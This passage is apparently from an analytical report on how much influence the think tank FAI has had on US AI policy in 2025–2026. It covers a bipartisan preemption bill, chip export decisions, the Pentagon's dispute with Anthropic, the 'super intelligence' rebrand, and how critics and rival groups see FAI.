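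The best evidence of FAI's influence is the definition of a developer that the Great American AI Act draft shares with Ball's bill. Ball's bill has a 24-word sentence under which anyone who substantially modifies an existing model counts as the developer of the new version. All 24 words appear in the same order in the draft, which only adds "artificial intelligence" before "model" in two places. The first part of the definition is also nearly identical. Two drafters would not produce this by chance, so unless both copied an earlier text, someone working on the draft used Ball's.

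This contribution can be traced to FAI more clearly than anything in the Action Plan. Ball published the text on FAI's website as a senior fellow there, about eight months before OpenAI hired him. But the shared definition appears in the section on preemption, and most of the rest of the draft came from elsewhere. According to Bullock, some of its transparency provisions are "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The threshold of 50 people also comes from that law. Ball acknowledged building on SB 53 too, so part of the resemblance between the two bills comes from this shared source.

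Ball wrote that he took the concept for his other disclosure rule, on how chatbots are meant to behave, from Trump's order on "woke AI," which he had helped draft while in government. FAI therefore got this idea from the administration, and Obernolte and Trahan did not adopt it.

The two bills also differ in which state laws they would block. Ball's covered only four areas, while the draft would block any state law that specifically regulates AI development, and Bullock thinks courts would read that broadly. He argues that the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Ball's four areas do not seem to cover that law. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrow the preemption.

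Obernolte and Trahan have explained the bill, but their accounts don't establish where its wording came from. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that she came to support a bill because of Anthropic's Mythos model. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they stressed that a lasting policy had to be "written by both parties." These accounts suggest that a similar bill would have been written without Ball. He probably influenced the bill's definition of a developer, and the idea for its three-year limit may have come from him.

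FAI's claim about funding is weaker. It told supporters that the bill requests $100 million for CAISI, "in line with" King's recommendations. The draft would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. An authorization only permits the spending, and the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money.

King had called for more support for CAISI, but neither FAI's letter nor Drayson gives the amount he recommended, so the only known match is that he and the sponsors both wanted more. The sponsors also had a practical reason to increase the budget, because their draft would have CAISI license the auditors and review their reports, which it could not do without more staff.

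### Where preemption stands in late 2026

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats' AI commission also found it inadequate. Bullock noted that neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of party leaders.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among its five original cosponsors. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), it draws on the Great American AI Act and would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. In their summary, the sponsors promise uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan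 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like the other bills, it must pass by January 3 or be reintroduced in the next Congress.

By the autumn, Republicans were split over more than states' rights. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro, who wants Congress to speed up AI adoption, describes populist conservatives worried about job losses, children, the environment and corporate power. Some have found allies on the left. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Bernie Sanders have both joined a "pro-human" AI movement. Republicans with these concerns have little reason to free AI companies from state laws, even for three years.

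Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the result will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. This is awkward for FAI because its training program has drawn on Republican offices in Congress. Its best remaining link to a federal AI law may be the draft that repeats Ball's definition, because Trahan will be in the majority.

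## Where did the administration reject FAI's advice, and how do outsiders judge FAI?

The Trump administration went against the views of people at FAI on two large questions. It let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell chips to China that Sam Hammond wanted to withhold. It also shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, despite protests from FAI's president, its general counsel and Dean Ball. Few outsiders have judged FAI's influence at any length. Supporters have seen much of its flattering press through FAI's own summaries, and critics of Trump's AI policy usually blame someone other than FAI.

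### Chip sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell in China under earlier US export controls. The administration blocked those sales in the spring of 2025, then reversed itself in July. In August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell such chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Hammond, who had asked OSTP to control the H20, attacked the arrangement in a City Journal article, which FAI's letter for the third quarter of 2025 lists as "Trump's Misguided Chips Deal with China."

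The two sides disagree about what Chinese AI companies would do without Nvidia. Critics of the sales think they would run short of computing power. Ben Buchanan, who helped design the chip controls as an adviser to President Biden, said the sales put American dominance in AI at risk, "all in favor of one chipmaker's near-term profits." Transformer's July 2025 newsletter issue, *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, quotes him. Sacks argued that Chinese companies would buy from Huawei instead, and that their money would help Huawei catch up. The answer depends largely on how many good chips Huawei can make.

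Later that year Hammond wrote "No Blackwell Chips for Beijing," about what was then Nvidia's newest generation of chips, for the American Conservative. He also discussed AI and China on Steve Bannon's program. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, so this was a bigger defeat for Hammond than the summer deal. Trump did leave Blackwell out, as Hammond had wanted, but many others had asked for the same thing and there is no evidence that his article made a difference.

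Trump announced these decisions himself, and Nvidia had much better access to him than FAI did. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House shortly before the July reversal. Sacks was on the same side as Huang. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser from venture capital, as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. This doesn't prove that either Huang or Sacks changed Trump's mind, but there is more evidence for their influence than for the other side's.

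Nvidia may also have discouraged some of its critics. The blog Astral Codex Ten says the company lobbies constantly to sell advanced chips to China. It quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, on "widespread fear among think tank researchers and policy experts" whose work goes against Nvidia's interests. But it also cites David Cowan, an FAI fellow, as an even harsher critic of the company.

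Hammond also backed Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act as a bipartisan answer to smuggling. The bill would make chip companies verify where their products end up. A Financial Times investigation had found that smugglers moved at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips to China within a few months. Cotton used the AI Action Plan's line on location verification to promote his bill. But Transformer reported that same week that the House Foreign Affairs Committee was considering periodic location checks instead of continuous ones. Trade groups still called the requirements "burdensome."

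In the second quarter of 2026, Hammond and Daniel King published an article endorsing the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American controls on chipmaking equipment. They called it the missing piece in the country's export control strategy. In its letter for that quarter, FAI reported the committee vote on the model theft bill King had worked on, but for the MATCH Act it listed only the article. FAI had not reported a vote on the Chip Security Act in any of its letters by then either. Since FAI announces progress on much smaller matters, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act had probably not got far by the middle of 2026.

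Ball was more skeptical of export controls when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in late 2025 about chipmaking equipment and its components. According to FAI's summary, he argued that controls on this equipment cost American firms a great deal and did little to hold China back, and he proposed reforms to fix both problems. Only a quarter earlier, FAI had told supporters that the Action Plan reflected its people's advice to strengthen controls on semiconductor manufacturing.

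Hammond and Ball did not flatly contradict each other, since someone can want to deny China finished chips and still doubt that controls on chipmaking tools work. The MATCH Act might answer part of Ball's complaint, because American toolmakers lose less if their Dutch and Japanese competitors face the same limits. Still, members of Congress could cite Hammond and King to support tighter equipment controls or Ball to argue that the existing ones had failed, so someone at FAI could claim to have recommended whichever course Congress took.

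### The Pentagon and Anthropic

FAI's people were more united in the dispute over Anthropic. In early 2026 the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could endanger national security, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

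Graves and Max Bodach, FAI's executive vice president, responded with an article titled "FAI Experts: Blacklisting Anthropic Weakens U.S. AI Leadership." FAI's general counsel, Tim Hwang, and research fellow Sam Roland filed a brief supporting Anthropic's emergency request for a stay, which would have suspended the exclusion during the case. According to FAI's letter for the first quarter of 2026, they argued that the government must follow a fair process set out by Congress before excluding any American company from contracts on national security grounds. This argument let them support Anthropic in court without defending its limits on military use.

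Ball was the most visible critic. He discussed the dispute on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast and CNN, and in interviews with The Atlantic, Bloomberg and Gizmodo. FAI called him the "go-to expert" on the subject. He was harder to dismiss as a partisan opponent because he had drafted the administration's AI strategy less than a year before.

Ball also objected to contract terms that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, had proposed for AI systems. He told the agency that the terms would undermine both their own purpose and the administration's wider AI goals. Six of his colleagues later filed a separate comment, arguing that the agency was trying to solve too many problems at once, regardless of how an AI system would be used or how risky it was.

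The Pentagon did not back down. Hegseth and Trump had the authority to act and used it, and Ball's public criticism did not stop them. A federal judge in California blocked some of the government's measures in March, but in April the appeals court in Washington refused the stay that FAI had supported in a brief. FAI's letter for the second quarter mentions the conflict only because the Financial Times had quoted Hwang and Ball on it.

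FAI was also defending Anthropic, one of its own corporate supporters, as it had before. In 2025 Hwang filed a brief in Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action over the works Anthropic used to train its models. He asked the appeals court to pause the case, which he said could be a "death knell" for the company. In the second quarter of 2026, FAI was one of three organizations helping Anthropic review how its models handle free expression and political conversations.

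But the Pentagon dispute set one FAI supporter's interests against another's. OpenAI, which FAI also lists as a supporter, took over military work from Anthropic, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026). Ball was therefore attacking a decision that benefited OpenAI, which hired him a few months later, so his position is hard to explain by money.

### Who followed whom on "super intelligence"?

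Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" about six weeks before FAI renamed its AI program after it. He had polled his Truth Social followers on what to call the technology, and "superior intelligence" won at least one poll, according to Walker (2026), *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. On September 22, 2026, he told the United Nations that all US documents would switch to "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. On October 4, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

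FAI published an article with "Super Intelligence" in its title on October 21 and renamed its program on November 2. Hammond explained the change in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*. He wrote that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess engines to spam filters, while "super intelligence" means persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several ways and may soon do so in every field. He thought such systems needed their own laws and concepts, and that it would be a mistake to treat them as an extension of old debates about social media algorithms.

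Hammond did not mention Trump's order or the task force. He came closest in a postscript that compared the name change to the renaming of the Gulf of America and offered a browser extension to replace "AI" with "SI" on every web page. He may well have believed in the distinction for years, but FAI followed the president on the name itself.

Hammond's definition does not fit Trump's policy. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump ordered all federal departments in September to replace the old term with the new one. Taken literally, the order would apply the term "super intelligence" even to a spam filter. Hammond wrote that FAI would avoid lumping ordinary algorithms together with the most advanced systems, and he recommended that this and future administrations do the same, which would mean using the term less broadly than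 Trump does.

The administration has not taken this advice. On November 13, during an outage that grounded flights nationwide, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin corrected a reporter who had said "AI." Hendrix (2026) recounts the exchange in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* and treats the renaming as Trump's own campaign. Some agencies were still saying "AI" in early December, which Giella attributes to confusion about the term.

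There is no sign that anyone from FAI advises the Super Intelligence Force. Trump chose four officials to lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

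None of the six is known to have held a post at FAI. Kupor was a headline speaker at its 2025 gala, but that is evidence only of access. Michael had publicly argued the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, so he and FAI were on opposite sides of that dispute. Kratsios is not one of the four leaders.

The task force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). FAI could take part as a public interest group, but it would be one of many participants. The largest AI companies already had more direct access, since Trump met their leaders the week before he announced the task force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports.

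FAI's older contacts may also count for less than they did in 2025, and it may need to build new ones. By June 2026, Sacks had stepped back from daily work and Krishnan was preparing to leave, and Axios reported that influence was moving to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In The Information, Schwartz's *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality* describes staff turnover and turf battles that upended the administration's early opposition to regulation.

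### Press profiles and rankings

FAI often cites three pieces of press coverage from 2025. In January 2026 it wrote that one of them, a Politico article, had described it as "a major force influencing the federal government's AI agenda." The quoted words are FAI's, and the original article is not available to check them against. When the article was new, FAI described it more modestly, telling supporters that Politico had published a "mini-profile on our influence in the AI sphere." FAI did not quote a strong judgment from the profile at that time, though the profile may have contained one.

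The second is a profile in Inc. headlined "Meet the Rave-Throwing Think Tank Shaping the Tech Right." Here too, only FAI's account of the profile is available. It told supporters that the magazine had followed FAI's rise from Silicon Valley to "a position of notable influence in Washington." The headline credits FAI with shaping a political movement, not government policy.

The third is Julia Black's list for The Information, *The Most Important Think Tanks for Tech to Know*. Black wrote that a new generation of organizations with deep Silicon Valley ties, many with tech funders and board members, was steering debates on tech regulation, government spending and immigration. Her entry on FAI is behind a paywall, but FAI quoted two passages from it in its letter for the first quarter of 2025. In one, Black wrote that FAI wants to modernize government, partly with better technology, and in the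 other that it plans to keep targeting red tape that slows data center construction. Both describe FAI's goals. The list also came out months before the Action Plan, so it cannot be evidence that FAI influenced the plan.

### Critics and money

The Revolving Door Project, a group on the left that looks for hidden influence on AI policy, blames the administration's policy on tech executives and investors. Its July 2026 tracker profiled Sacks, Kratsios, Larry Ellison, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, the OpenAI lobbyist Chris Lehane and Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm is a16z. It cited reports that Musk, Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg persuaded Trump in May to drop a stricter order on frontier models. It also cited a former White House official's claim, possibly exaggerated, that a16z's chief lobbyist can veto any AI proposal. The tracker covered Kratsios's years with Peter Thiel but not his FAI board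 seat, and it never named FAI, which suggests the group did not consider FAI important enough to mention.

Populist conservatives have mostly criticized the same people. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that the Action Plan ignored how much water data centers use, and later joined Florida Governor Ron DeSantis in defending the right of states to make their own AI rules. Neither objection was about FAI. Bannon had Hammond on his program to talk about China, and on chip exports, at least, Hammond agrees more with the populists than with Sacks.

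Writers on AI safety reacted well to the plan, which is the closest they came to judging FAI's work. Transformer found it surprisingly good on research into controlling AI systems, on testing and on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but credited the administration and did not mention FAI. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the plan "at best a start" and regretted that it did not discuss humans losing control of AI. Astral Codex Ten, which is popular with people concerned about AI risk, advertised Hammond's fellowship for policy staff, which suggests some goodwill toward FAI but is not a judgment of its influence.

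The sharpest objection to money from Coefficient Giving, an FAI donor, concerns another think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* looked at CSET, which received $97 million from Coefficient Giving between 2019 and 2021. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House and brought in Buchanan, whose Georgetown salary the government reimbursed. Buchanan then worked on the chip export limits. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, had invested early in Anthropic, which later asked Trump to keep the limits.

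Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that arrangements like this let AI companies shape policy from the inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

A critic could make a similar case against FAI, since it takes Coefficient Giving's money and Hammond favors strict chip controls. Neither Cruz nor the Examiner did so in this dispute. FAI's industry money would give a critic a stronger argument. Its 2025 gala had more than 45 sponsors, including several leading AI developers. FAI has since started a project, Frontier Legal Defense, to protect AI from "government overreach and novel legal threats," and in October 2026 it filed a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

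FAI says its donors share its view that technology is outpacing the institutions meant to govern it, and that it uses their money for lasting policy results "rather than ivory-tower research or performative donor service." This was a general statement, not a reply to a particular critic. FAI's open voice policy is a better defense against the charge that donors tell its scholars what to write. Neither the statement nor the policy addresses the Examiner's subtler point that donors can shape a debate by choosing which scholars to fund.

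### The America First Policy Institute and other rivals

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) has much stronger ties to Trump's cabinet than FAI. Former Trump officials worked there between his two terms, and in 2024 he picked one of its leaders to run his transition. *Inside the other think tank orbiting Trump world* (Waldman and Bravender, 2024) described that as a sign of AFPI's growing influence. Half a dozen cabinet secretaries have ties to AFPI, and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins cofounded it, according to *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development*, a Washington Post story that ran in the Daily Herald. The administration quickly adopted policies AFPI had prepared on immigration, trade and taxes.

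AFPI started work on AI later than FAI, though, whose AI program dates from April 2023. AFPI announced a $10 million, three-year effort on AI and workers in November 2025, four months after the Action Plan, and its chairman, former congressman Chris Stewart, had few specific ideas at that stage. The Post credited the White House's AI policy mainly to Sacks, Kratsios and Krishnan rather than to either think tank. In 2025, FAI was probably more useful to officials who wanted detailed AI proposals, while AFPI had more friends who could get a proposal to the president.

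Other groups have tried to win influence through elections, which FAI, as a charity, cannot do. A super PAC backed by Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged more than $100 million for candidates friendly to the industry. According to the Revolving Door Project, it spent over $8 million to help narrowly defeat Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, in a New York primary. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported in March that a former Trump aide had started the Innovation Council to spend another $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda. Months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record that the council's advocacy arm had spent directly on federal elections, and little activity beyond videos and social media posts.
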